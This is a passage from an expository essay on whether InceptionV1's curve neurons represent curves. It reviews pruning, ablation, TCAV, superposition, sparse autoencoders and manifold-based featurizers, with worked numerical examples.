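Here u(m, k) is the weight from neuron k in mixed3a to channel m, and v(i, j, m) is the weight from that channel to the curve neuron at grid position (i, j). The product of these weights leaves out the ReLU applied between them. Wherever a channel's pre-activation is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so connections through that channel contribute nothing for that part of the image.

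Multiplying out the weights from the pixels can be misleading. A complex Gabor detector, for example, responds to edges of either kind, but it adds two filters with opposite weights, so the product is w + (−w) = 0, as if the neuron ignored edges. Voss and colleagues found a real example in 3b:345, which detects boundaries between coarse and fine texture. Neurons two layers earlier affect it strongly, but their influence is positive in some pictures and negative in others, and it mostly cancels out in the product.

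The arcs of positive weights are probably real, because ignoring a ReLU is unlikely to accidentally produce a neat arc that rotates with the neuron's orientation. But a connection that appears weak in the product could be strong in some pictures, which matters for the claim that the neurons have no second function. Calculating the gradient for individual pictures would avoid this problem, because the gradient accounts for which channels are active.

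Even without the ReLU, most of the weights remain unexplained. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of another cause of firing, but they acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. A curve neuron has 6,400 multiplied-out weights. Suppose that 200 of them equal 1, the other 6,200 have a size of 0.05, and every input has an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 200. If the small ones have random signs, they typically add or subtract only about 4 in total. If they are all positive, they add 310, more than the large ones. The importance of the small weights therefore depends on whether their contributions add up or cancel, which one can't tell from their sizes. Voss and colleagues also left the question open, and noted that polysemantic neurons are a reason to suspect that small weights matter.

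One could test this by deleting the unexplained weights from InceptionV1 and checking whether the curve neurons still respond as before. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) developed a method for such experiments in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. They looked for a small set of kernels, each a grid of weights between two neurons, that preserves a chosen neuron's activations when all the other kernels are set to zero. They did not retrain the network, so the kernels they kept had the same weights as in the original. To choose the kernels, they estimated each one's effect by multiplying the activations it produces by the gradient of the neuron's response.

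They tried this on 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including a version of Inception, and compared activations before and after pruning on 2,000 images. Choosing kernels by estimated effect preserved the activations better than choosing those with the largest weights. This is a problem for the Circuits group's usual practice of examining the largest weights first, because a large weight has little effect if its input neuron is rarely active.

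A small circuit was often enough to reproduce a neuron's activations, but the number of kernels needed varied greatly between neurons. Hamblin and colleagues examined all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of a version of AlexNet trained to favour small weights. With half the relevant kernels removed, every neuron's activations still correlated above 0.99 with the originals. With further pruning, some neurons' activations quickly diverged from the originals, while others stayed close with only 0.1% of their kernels. For one AlexNet neuron, 13 kernels out of 12,864 reproduced the activations closely. The neuron's computed image looked complicated, but the small circuit mainly detected a magenta dot.

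The method can also reveal whether a neuron uses different weights for different stimuli. Hamblin and colleagues showed drawn arcs to an AlexNet neuron that detects concentric circles and extracted a circuit for each of two arcs at different orientations. Each circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes at its own orientation but no longer responded to other orientations. The two circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels. The neuron therefore seems to use separate sets of weights for different orientations but the same weights for different sizes. Researchers could run the same experiment on a curve neuron, comparing the circuits for drawn arcs with those for curves in textured photographs. If the circuits for textured curves needed many more kernels, that would help explain why the hand-built network fails on texture.

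Deleting every neuron without a clear label would be a poor version of this test, because such neurons may carry part of the signal. One example is neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the Circuits group could not categorise. Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder to that layer, a small network that rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. It separated the neuron's activity into several features, including brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. Some of the edge information in conv2d1 therefore passes through a neuron that does not fit the simple sequence from edges to lines to curves.

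## Whether the network uses the curve signal

Tracing edges and lines through the early layers shows how the curve neurons get their activations, but not whether the network needs those activations to name the object in a photograph.

Claims that link a network to a concept such as curves have three levels of strength. The weakest claim is that a neuron's activation correlates with the concept. A stronger claim is that a layer contains readable information about the concept. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's activations whether the concept is in the picture. The strongest claim is that later computation in the network depends on the concept.

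A neuron's activation can correlate with curves, and a probe can detect curves from it, even if the network doesn't use that signal. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 when a curve is present and 0 otherwise. Its activation correlates perfectly with curves, and a probe with a threshold of 2.5 never makes a mistake. But if every weight leading out of the neuron is zero, removing the neuron would change nothing in the later layers. Training seldom produces such a clear case, but information can certainly be readable in places where it may not matter. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found that probes could identify colours accurately at every depth they tested, but this doesn't imply that every label depends on colour.

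The definition of representation quoted near the start, which requires a part of a model to play a role in the prediction, comes from Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). In his example, part of a network represents addition if it becomes active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

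### Neurons that take curves as input

Olah and colleagues call a later neuron a client of any earlier neuron it relies on. They report that the clients of the curve neurons detect things made of curves, including circles, spirals and surfaces that curve in three dimensions, and that the weights connect them in the expected way. For example, one would expect a circle detector to have positive weights from arch detectors at the top of the patch and from bowl detectors at the bottom. Mixed3b also has circle and spiral detectors, but neurons in the same layer don't feed each other, so the direct clients of the ten curve neurons are in the next layer, mixed4a.

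These connections support the curve label, because input from a clock detector would do little to help detect spirals. They are also evidence that the network uses the curve signal, at least in the next layer. If a curve neuron's activation rises by Δa and its weight to a neuron in the next layer is w, that neuron's pre-activation changes by about w · Δa, unless max-pooling or a ReLU between them blocks the change. Max-pooling can block it if a neighbouring position has a higher activation.

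It is harder to get from the client to the label. Seven blocks of layers, from mixed4a to mixed5b, lie between the curve neurons and the class scores, and the effects of different paths can cancel. Suppose that one extra unit of curve activation raises a circle neuron by 2 and a spiral neuron by 1. If each unit of circle activation adds 3 to the score for "clock" and each unit of spiral activation subtracts 6, the total effect on the score is

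2 × 3 − 1 × 6 = 0

Both units that receive the curve signal depend on it, but the score for "clock" does not, because their effects on that score cancel out. Such effects are very unlikely to cancel for every label in every picture, so the weights make it likely that some label scores depend on curves, though they don't show how much.

### One neuron that fits two concepts

How the network uses a neuron's signal could also help decide between two descriptions of that neuron. For example, neuron 4a:406 responds to upward-facing arcs in drawings and to the rims of cups and pans in photographs. A round rim seen from above forms an ellipse whose near side is an upward-facing curve. Pictures of tilted rims therefore nearly always contain such a curve, and the neuron's activation correlates with both concepts.

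The Circuits group prefers to call this neuron a tilted-circle detector, but also offers it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. The group thinks most layers deal with either abstract shapes or objects in the world, and that mixed4a is a transition between the two, so interpreting some of its neurons requires judgement.

Drawings of whole ellipses would help show which shape the neuron responds to most strongly. To find out how the network uses the neuron, one could remove it and measure how accuracy changes for each class. If later layers use its output as evidence of a rim, accuracy should fall for coffee mugs and frying pans but not for bananas. If they use it as evidence of any upward-facing curve, accuracy should fall for bananas too.

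### Removing neurons

Ablation means removing a neuron to see what changes. Researchers usually do this by setting the neuron's activation to zero for every picture and leaving the rest of the network as it was.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They studied a small network that recognises handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the tiny photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, and a 50-layer ImageNet network. For each neuron, they calculated

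selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for zebras and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to zebras has a selectivity of 1.

In the digit network, selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage that ablation caused (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective neurons again mattered no more than others.

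This result has little bearing on curve neurons, although people sometimes cite it against neurons with clear labels. Clocks, plates and wheels all excite 3b:379, so it would probably have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues would then count it among the unselective neurons, which mattered at least as much as the selective ones. They state that they did not examine selectivity for features.

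They also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and compared the five that did best on new pictures with the five that did worst. The best five lost less accuracy when neurons were removed. So if InceptionV1 lost little accuracy without one curve neuron, that might only mean that it is a good network.

Overall accuracy can also hide large effects on a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) followed up on the work of Morcos and colleagues. According to Freiesleben's summary of the paper, removing single neurons hardly changed overall accuracy but reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

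Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of neurons from a version of the image network VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The neurons came from the last convolutional layer, which has 512. For each kind of scene, they ranked the neurons by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on the training images, then tested the effect of removing groups on new images. The four neurons that mattered most for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%.

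| Neurons left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 kinds of scene |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| none (guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class left accuracy at 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. The last column of the table shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure. If every class has the same number of test images, failing on every ski resort would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It actually fell by 0.7 points, so accuracy on other scenes must have dropped slightly too.

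Bau and colleagues picked neurons that mattered and found that they had sensible labels. The argument about curve neurons goes from a label to a role in the network, so testing it would require picking neurons by their labels instead. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. Neuron 39 near the output of ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, and when they removed it, accuracy fell mostly for cats and their relatives. They saw a similar pattern in a vision transformer. These are only a few examples, but they show that a neuron's label can predict which classes will lose accuracy when it is removed.

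In most of their work, Ji and colleagues generate new pictures from a proposed label and check whether the neuron fires. This is a good test of the label, but it changes the picture rather than the network, so it can't show what later layers do with the neuron's output.

The neurons in both studies are close to the output, where a neuron may matter for only a few classes. A curve neuron probably contributes a little to hundreds of classes, so removing it might cause many small losses rather than one large one. The total loss could still be large. In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, removing neurons from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones.

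### What ablation can miss

Removing a curve neuron may have little effect because other neurons carry the same signal. Suppose a later neuron's activation equals the higher of two curve neurons' activations, and both curve neurons have an activation of 100 for the same curve. Removing either one leaves the later neuron at 100, but removing both takes it to zero. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

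InceptionV1 probably has this kind of redundancy for curves. Neighbouring curve detectors respond to overlapping ranges of orientation. Zeroing all ten would still leave the double curve detectors and at least part of the extra curve directions that Gorton found.

One can remove a feature that is spread over several neurons by subtracting its direction from the layer's activations:

a′ = a − (a · v) v

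Here a is the list of activations at one position and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. For example, if two neurons have activations of 5 and 0 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), then a · v = 3 and the new activations are 3.2 and −2.4. The new activations have no component along v, but the second neuron's activation is now negative, which a ReLU cannot produce.

Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. Later layers may fail because they receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, not because they lack information about curves. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. 3b:379 is normally zero, as it is on 89% of patches, whereas fixing it at its average would signal a faint curve everywhere in the picture. But zero can be unnatural too. If all ten curve neurons were set to zero,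 the circle detectors in mixed3b would still fire for a plate, and later layers would receive a signal for a circle but none for its curves. A fair experiment would also remove ten other neurons from the same branch, to measure how much damage removing any ten causes.

Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn curve neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablation tests only a network that developed with the neuron present. A network that never had curve neurons might have learned another way to recognise clocks just as well. To find out, researchers would have to discourage curve neurons during training, as the Meta AI study did with class selectivity.

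### Adding a little of a concept

Kim and colleagues asked whether slightly increasing a concept would raise a class score. Their method, TCAV, starts with a set of pictures that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

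For each picture x of a zebra, the method then calculates how quickly the score for "zebra" rises as the activations move along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the layer's activations, h is the function that turns them into the class score, and ∇h is its gradient. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

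Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In InceptionV1, this test removed a misleading result for mixed4a, where dots had seemed important for recognizing zebras.

They also tested the method in a case where they knew roughly the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. By testing the networks on pictures without captions, they could estimate how much each relied on the picture itself. TCAV scores closely followed these estimates for cabs and cucumbers. By contrast, 50 people shown maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most identified the more important concept only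 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

A known weakness of TCAV is that it counts only the sign of S(x). If stripes raise the zebra score by a negligible amount in 90 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. If they raise it a great deal in 60 pictures and lower it slightly in the rest, it is 0.6. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that the sign also makes the score unstable for concepts with little effect. More example pictures give a more reliable direction, but when S(x) is close to zero, a tiny error can still turn a yes into a no. They propose replacing each yes or no with

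Φ(α · S(x))

The function Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a negligible effect counts as about half a vote. The number α sets how steeply it rises.

This change doesn't solve the problem of choosing a layer. *GCAV* (2025) reports that TCAV scores in InceptionV1 varied greatly between layers. In mixed4e, every concept tested had a high score for zebras. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the direction also depends on the choice of random pictures, and cites earlier work showing that it depends on the concept's position in the picture. Position could matter a great deal for curves because Kim and colleagues treat each position in a layer separately. A direction in mixed3b would therefore have about 376,000 components, and one learned from curves in the centre of the picture might not work for a curve in a corner.

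Another problem is that a concept's score absorbs the contributions of other concepts that correlate with it (*ICON decomposition*, 2026). Freiesleben gives the example of a collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so the "basketball" direction might represent "orange" instead. Similarly, a curve direction learned from photographs of clocks and plates would partly represent clocks and plates. Drawn arcs, with straight lines for comparison, would make better examples, although a direction learned from drawings may not fit photographs perfectly.

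Even a reliable TCAV score wouldn't replace ablation. It shows that more of a concept would raise the class score. This can be true when the picture contains none of the concept and the network recognised it by other means.

### The objection that matching a concept is not enough

Leavitt and Morcos object to explaining networks through neurons that match concepts. They argue that finding such a neuron shows only that it exists, and that researchers too often assume without testing that it is responsible for part of the network's behaviour. They include the work of Olah and colleagues in this criticism.

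They show what a better claim would look like by improving a weak hypothesis step by step. The final version uses curves as its example and makes predictions that could turn out to be false. If the network depends on single curve-selective neurons, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

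Freiesleben agrees, and considers the evidence that single neurons represent human concepts very weak. He would accept that neurons represent concepts in a network where they respond to those concepts and removing them destroys the concepts' role in the prediction. But he assumes that removing all 37 neurons linked to aeroplanes in one network would probably do little harm, because removing single neurons does little. Bau and colleagues found that removing 20 neurons together did far more damage than removing four, which makes his assumption doubtful. However, they selected those neurons for their importance, so a group selected by label might matter less.

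Olah and colleagues answered a version of the objection a few months before Leavitt and Morcos published theirs. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. For example, deleting the negative weights from opposing curves should make a curve neuron fire for strong flipped curves.

This is a good reply to the objection that the claims are untestable, but a weaker one to the objection that nobody has shown what the neurons are for, because the prediction concerns the neuron's own response and not the label. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole network's behaviour, and hope that researchers can eventually use the narrower claims to build the broader ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly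 finds that causal and mechanistic studies come closer to the standard set by Leavitt and Morcos, but still lack stable units to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

None of the seven arguments for the curve neurons uses ablation. Olah and colleagues do not report how much accuracy InceptionV1 would lose without the ten neurons, or which classes would be affected. Tools for such a test existed, since the Circuits group reports that its work on curves led it to edit circuits to switch off part of a neuron's behaviour.

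The experiment that Leavitt and Morcos describe would be fairly easy to run on InceptionV1. One could silence the ten curve neurons and compare the drop in accuracy for clocks and plates with the drop for bookcases and envelopes, then repeat the test with ten other neurons from the same branch. If accuracy dropped much more for the round objects, and only when the curve neurons were silenced, that would be strong evidence that the network uses them to choose a label. If there were no such difference, the next step would be to also remove the curve directions that Gorton found, because they might be making up for the silenced neurons.

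## Curves as patterns across many neurons

The extra curve directions in mixed3b suggest that single neurons may be the wrong unit for studying curves. In real networks, some neurons are polysemantic, and one property, such as a curve's orientation, may depend on several neurons at once. These networks therefore depart from the ideal, quoted in the interpretability essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, that each neuron of an image classifier fires for only one visual feature, such as a left-facing curve.

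### Storing cars in dog neurons

Olah and colleagues traced a case of superposition through InceptionV1's weights. Mixed4c contains a neuron that detects whole cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer, mixed4d, spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a pure car neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't result from a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves neurons.

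A small example shows how later layers could still separate the two. Imagine four neurons that each respond to a different view of a dog with an activation of 10, while a car raises all four to 5. Neurons in the next layer could then compute

car = max(0, a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 − 10)

dog_1 = max(0, a_1 − (a_2 + a_3 + a_4) / 3)

| Picture | Activations | Car reading | Reading for the first view of a dog |
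|---|---|---|---|
| dog, first view | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| car | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0 |
| two dogs, first and second views | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 6.7 |

Four neurons now carry five features, but two dogs together produce the same car reading as a car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely appear at the same place in the same picture. A layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but when n is large, it has far more nearly perpendicular ones. Features stored in these directions interfere with each other only slightly.

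Two large curves with very different orientations probably rarely appear at the same position in mixed3b, even if the photograph contains dozens of curves. Using one neuron to detect both would therefore cause few errors, which may be why the layer has double curve detectors.

### Reading an orientation from ten neurons

In a population code, several neurons with overlapping responses jointly represent one property. This idea from neuroscience explains how a layer can represent an orientation that none of its neurons is tuned to. Superposition, by contrast, puts unrelated features into the same neurons.

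Consider ten idealized curve neurons with preferred orientations 36° apart, starting at 0°. If a curve has orientation θ, neuron i responds with

r_i = 100 · max(0, cos(θ − θ_i))

where θ_i is its preferred orientation. A curve at 50° produces these activations:

| Preferred orientation | 324° | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 7 | 64 | 97 | 93 | 53 | 0 |

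The most active neuron, tuned to 36°, isn't enough to determine the curve's orientation, because a curve at 22° would also give an activation of 97. To combine all ten neurons, we can draw an arrow for each one in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its activation, and add up the arrows. The sum extends 161 units towards 0° and 192 towards 90°, so it points at 50° (the angle whose tangent is 192/161), which is the orientation of the curve. The length of the summed arrow shows how strongly a curve is present. If the curve were fainter and every activation halved, the arrow would be half as long but would point the same way.

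A family can still represent a curve's orientation when one of its neurons is missing. Without the neuron tuned to 72°, the arrows would add up to a direction of 38°, which is wrong by 12°. But a later layer doesn't have to weight all neurons equally, and the activations of 97 and 53 from the neurons at 36° and 108° are enough to work out both the strength and the orientation of the curve. The unevenly spaced neurons in mixed3b could likewise represent orientations that none of them is tuned to, though less precisely than the idealized neurons, because two nearly identical drawings can produce quite different activations.

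### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

A layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to examine. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions and describes each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i)

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active the feature is, b is a fixed list of numbers, and w_i and c_i determine when the feature becomes active. With more features than neurons, many different sums would reproduce the same activations. Training therefore minimises

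‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once. It includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise evade the penalty by making activations small and directions long.

Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1. For mixed3b she used only the 5 × 5 branch, with 768 features, eight times the number of neurons. She sampled activations from ten positions in each training image, favoring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce little activity. Training covered five billion activations, counting repeats. This sampling saved a lot of computation, but it made the SAE fit strong responses more closely than the weak ones that make up most of a curve neuron's firings.

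Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations that the neurons had missed, filling several gaps in the family's radial tuning curves.

Neuron 359 in mixed3b, a double curve detector, split mainly into three features. Two each responded to one of the neuron's two curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more SAEs with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

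This supports her suspicion, because the double feature would probably have been more stable if the network treated the two curves as one thing. But a higher penalty also discourages describing a single curve with two features, so we would expect it to favour the cleaner split. Nothing in InceptionV1 determines the right value of λ. The evidence would be stronger if some neurons in the next layer used one of the two curves but not the other.

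Gorton describes her work as a very early report. She presents examples she considers representative but doesn't try to show this systematically. She also assumed that each feature would be confined to one branch of a layer, but later found this was wrong. When she trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve features were among the most concentrated. The features she found remain valid, but an SAE trained on one branch can't separate features that are in superposition across several.

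*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) trained SAEs on whole layers for this reason, from mixed4a to mixed4e. These SAEs kept only the 32 largest feature activations instead of using a sparsity penalty. The features suggested that the 5 × 5 branch of mixed4a specialises in complex geometric shapes, which fits the report by Olah and colleagues that neurons just after mixed3b combine curves into shapes. In the later layers, the same branch mostly had features for animals. These results are also selected examples.

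### Searching for whole families

An SAE gives no indication that two of its features are rotated versions of each other. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, also by Gorton, adds this information by showing the network each image in 32 versions: 16 rotations and their mirror images. From the activations for the original image, the crosscoder has to predict the activations for all 32. Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version. Rotating a feature only requires moving its blocks around, so a program can compare two features in every relative position:

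S_ij = max over g of cos(f_i, g(f_j))

Here g ranges over the rotations and reflections. If one feature responds to arches and another to bowls, S is high because a half-turn makes them match. On a two-dimensional map based on these similarities, the features of mixed3b formed clusters that largely corresponded to the families the Circuits group had found by hand. A map of ordinary SAE features separated the families less clearly.

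This is useful support for the families, since nobody sorted the features by hand. However, the comparison counts rotated features as similar by definition, so it can show which features are related by rotation but not whether the network itself treats them as one family.

### Why a sparse autoencoder divides a circle

The population code makes it harder to say what Gorton's missing detectors are. If a layer represents orientation through the joint activity of several neurons, there is a direction for 50°, another for 51° and so on. An SAE could fill any gap by learning one of these directions, even if nothing in the network corresponds to a separate detector.

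The sparsity penalty gives it a reason to do so. Assume for simplicity that curves of all orientations lie on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and that an SAE has n evenly spaced directions for them. A curve that matches one of the directions needs a total activation of 1. A curve halfway between two of them needs both, with a total of

1 / cos(180° / n)

This is 1.051 for ten directions, 1.012 for 20 and 1.003 for 40. Each extra direction lowers the penalty a little, even though two perpendicular axes with positive and negative coordinates are enough to describe the whole circle.

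Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) confirmed this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* by training SAEs on points from a circle. SAEs with more features divided the circle into smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling until they had dozens of features. A feature manifold is a continuous set, like this circle, along which a property such as orientation varies. Covering it with many local features is called tiling.

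Their main concern was that tiling could use up features that an SAE needs for rarer things. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β when n SAE features cover it. If β is smaller than α, an SAE with N features discovers only about

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

different things, a shrinking fraction of N. In one simulation, a single common manifold absorbed so many of 100 million features that the SAE discovered only three million things.

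We don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on points at varying distances from the centre, and these SAEs did not keep tiling. Curve responses vary in strength, so they may be closer to this case than to a circle of fixed radius.

A language model provides further evidence against endless tiling. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. Ten features, which the paper compares to curve detectors, each respond to a certain range of counts and together cover 1 to 150. Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. The researchers suspect this is because the start of the line provides a natural anchor for the first range. Orientation has no starting point, so this explanation wouldn't apply directly to curves.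 Repeating Gorton's experiment with SAEs of several sizes would show whether the number of curve features levels off or keeps growing.

### Groups of features in language models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and together they act as coordinates. In shattering, each feature covers its own region, and few are active at once. In dilution, which lies between these two, many features cover partly overlapping regions.

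They tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, using properties such as temperature, colour and the day of the week. For each property, they added features one at a time and measured how well the chosen features reproduced the activations. The reconstruction kept improving long after the features outnumbered the dimensions that the manifold occupied. They concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, compares each feature to one of the blind men who touch different parts of an elephant.

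This could explain several complaints about SAEs. Two training runs may find different features because there are many equally good ways to divide up a manifold. Changing one feature may have erratic effects because it pushes the activations off the manifold. An automatic label for one feature may miss what the group represents. These explanations are plausible, but features could also differ between runs because they fit noise. It would help to check whether features that belong to known manifolds vary more between runs than other features.

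To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each feature is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit a model borrowed from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij · s_i · s_j + Σ h_i · s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. After allowing for the other features, J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. Both kinds of link can indicate a shared manifold. Features for arches and bowls, for example, would rarely be active together although they belong to the same family. In the test on Llama, these links separated features for colours, days and temperatures, whereas the similarity of their directions did not. That comparison used only nine features, three for each property, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general.

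### One block for all orientations

*Structuring Sparsity* applies this criticism to InceptionV1. Its main claim about curves is that the original neurons and Gorton's SAE features both give a fragmented view of one continuous manifold. Nick Cammarata, first author of the original curve study, co-wrote the paper. It comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that also produced the work by Michaud, Bhalla and their colleagues. Much of the recent case for manifolds in vision networks therefore comes from one group, which is also developing the alternative to SAEs.

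The alternative is a block-sparse featurizer. It groups directions into blocks, and limits how many blocks are active rather than how many directions. If D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g the block's coordinates, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ z_g · D_g

In the version that the researchers used for curves, the directions within a block are perpendicular to each other, and the coordinates come from projecting the activations onto them:

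z_g = γ · x · D_gᵀ

where γ is a single learned number. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, and sets the others to zero.

For example, suppose two blocks have coordinates (3, 4) and (4, 1). Their norms are 5 and about 4.1, so if only one block may be active, the featurizer keeps both coordinates of the first block. A method that kept the two largest numbers regardless of block would keep the 4 from each and lose the 3 and the 1. The coordinates (3, 4) can be read like the summed arrow of the ten idealized neurons, with the norm of 5 giving the strength of the feature and the angle of 53° giving the position on the manifold. Coordinates can be negative, so a two-dimensional block can represent a whole circle.

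The researchers justify this design by assuming that each list of activations is a sum of points from a few manifolds. If every manifold is equally likely to be active and every position within its block is equally likely, the most probable explanation minimises

½ ‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

Training penalizes an SAE separately for each direction it uses. Describing a circle faithfully takes two directions, while approximating one small arc takes only one. When the SAE can use only a few directions at once, it does best by covering the circle with many local features. The researchers therefore regard the tiling of curves as a predictable result of using the wrong assumption.

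The block method was tested on artificial data made by adding up points from four manifolds at a time, out of 128 that included circles, spheres and spirals. Single blocks reproduced between 93% and 97% of the variance of individual manifolds, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder that could use as many directions as each manifold required. The artificial data satisfied the block method's assumption exactly, so this test shows that the method works when the assumption is true, but not whether it is true of InceptionV1.

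For the curve experiment, the researchers gave each block 16 dimensions. One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, whereas each neuron or SAE feature responded only to a narrow range of orientations. The block's norm represents the presence of a curve, and its coordinates represent the curve's orientation.

The result is less surprising than the picture of ten petals merging into one suggests. A sixteen-dimensional block can hold ten separate neurons however their responses are arranged. Training favoured grouping them because neighbouring curve neurons respond to many of the same curves, and the penalty for using a block is the same however many of its dimensions it uses. The block therefore shows that curve responses are related closely enough for training to group them. Using smaller blocks would test how much this grouping depends on block size.

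### The Fourier modes of the curve block

The researchers next examined how the block's output changes as a curve rotates. Its output m(θ) returns to its starting point after a full turn, so it can be written as a sum of waves:

m(θ) = m_0 + Σ [u_ω · cos(ωθ) + v_ω · sin(ωθ)]

Each term, called a Fourier mode, repeats ω times per turn and traces a loop in a plane. If only the mode ω = 1 were present, the manifold would be a circle or ellipse. In the curve block, the first three modes contained 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

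The second mode offers an explanation for the echoes, the weak responses to flipped curves in earlier layers. It has the same value at θ and θ + 180°, while the first mode changes sign. A neuron could combine them as

r(θ) = max(0, cos θ + 1.5 · cos 2θ)

This gives 2.5 at the preferred orientation, zero at 90° and 0.5 at 180°, which produces a large petal with a small one opposite. With only the second mode, the two petals would be equal, as expected for straight lines. If the second mode had a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the small petal would disappear.

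*Structuring Sparsity* concludes that neurons whose responses repeat every half-turn are reading from this second mode. The calculation shows that such a mixture would produce echoes. But a block describes only the layer on which the featurizer was trained, and the curve neurons with echoes are in two layers, conv2d2 and mixed3a. The explanation requires a similar mode in both layers, which one block can't establish.

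Enough Fourier modes can describe any repeating response, including noise, so the researchers checked whether the higher modes could be an artefact. They replaced everything except the first mode with random noise of equal total variance and passed the result through the same block. The table shows their percentages and those calculated for two cases, the ten idealized neurons from the example above and ten neurons whose responses fall in a straight line from a peak to zero at 72° on either side.

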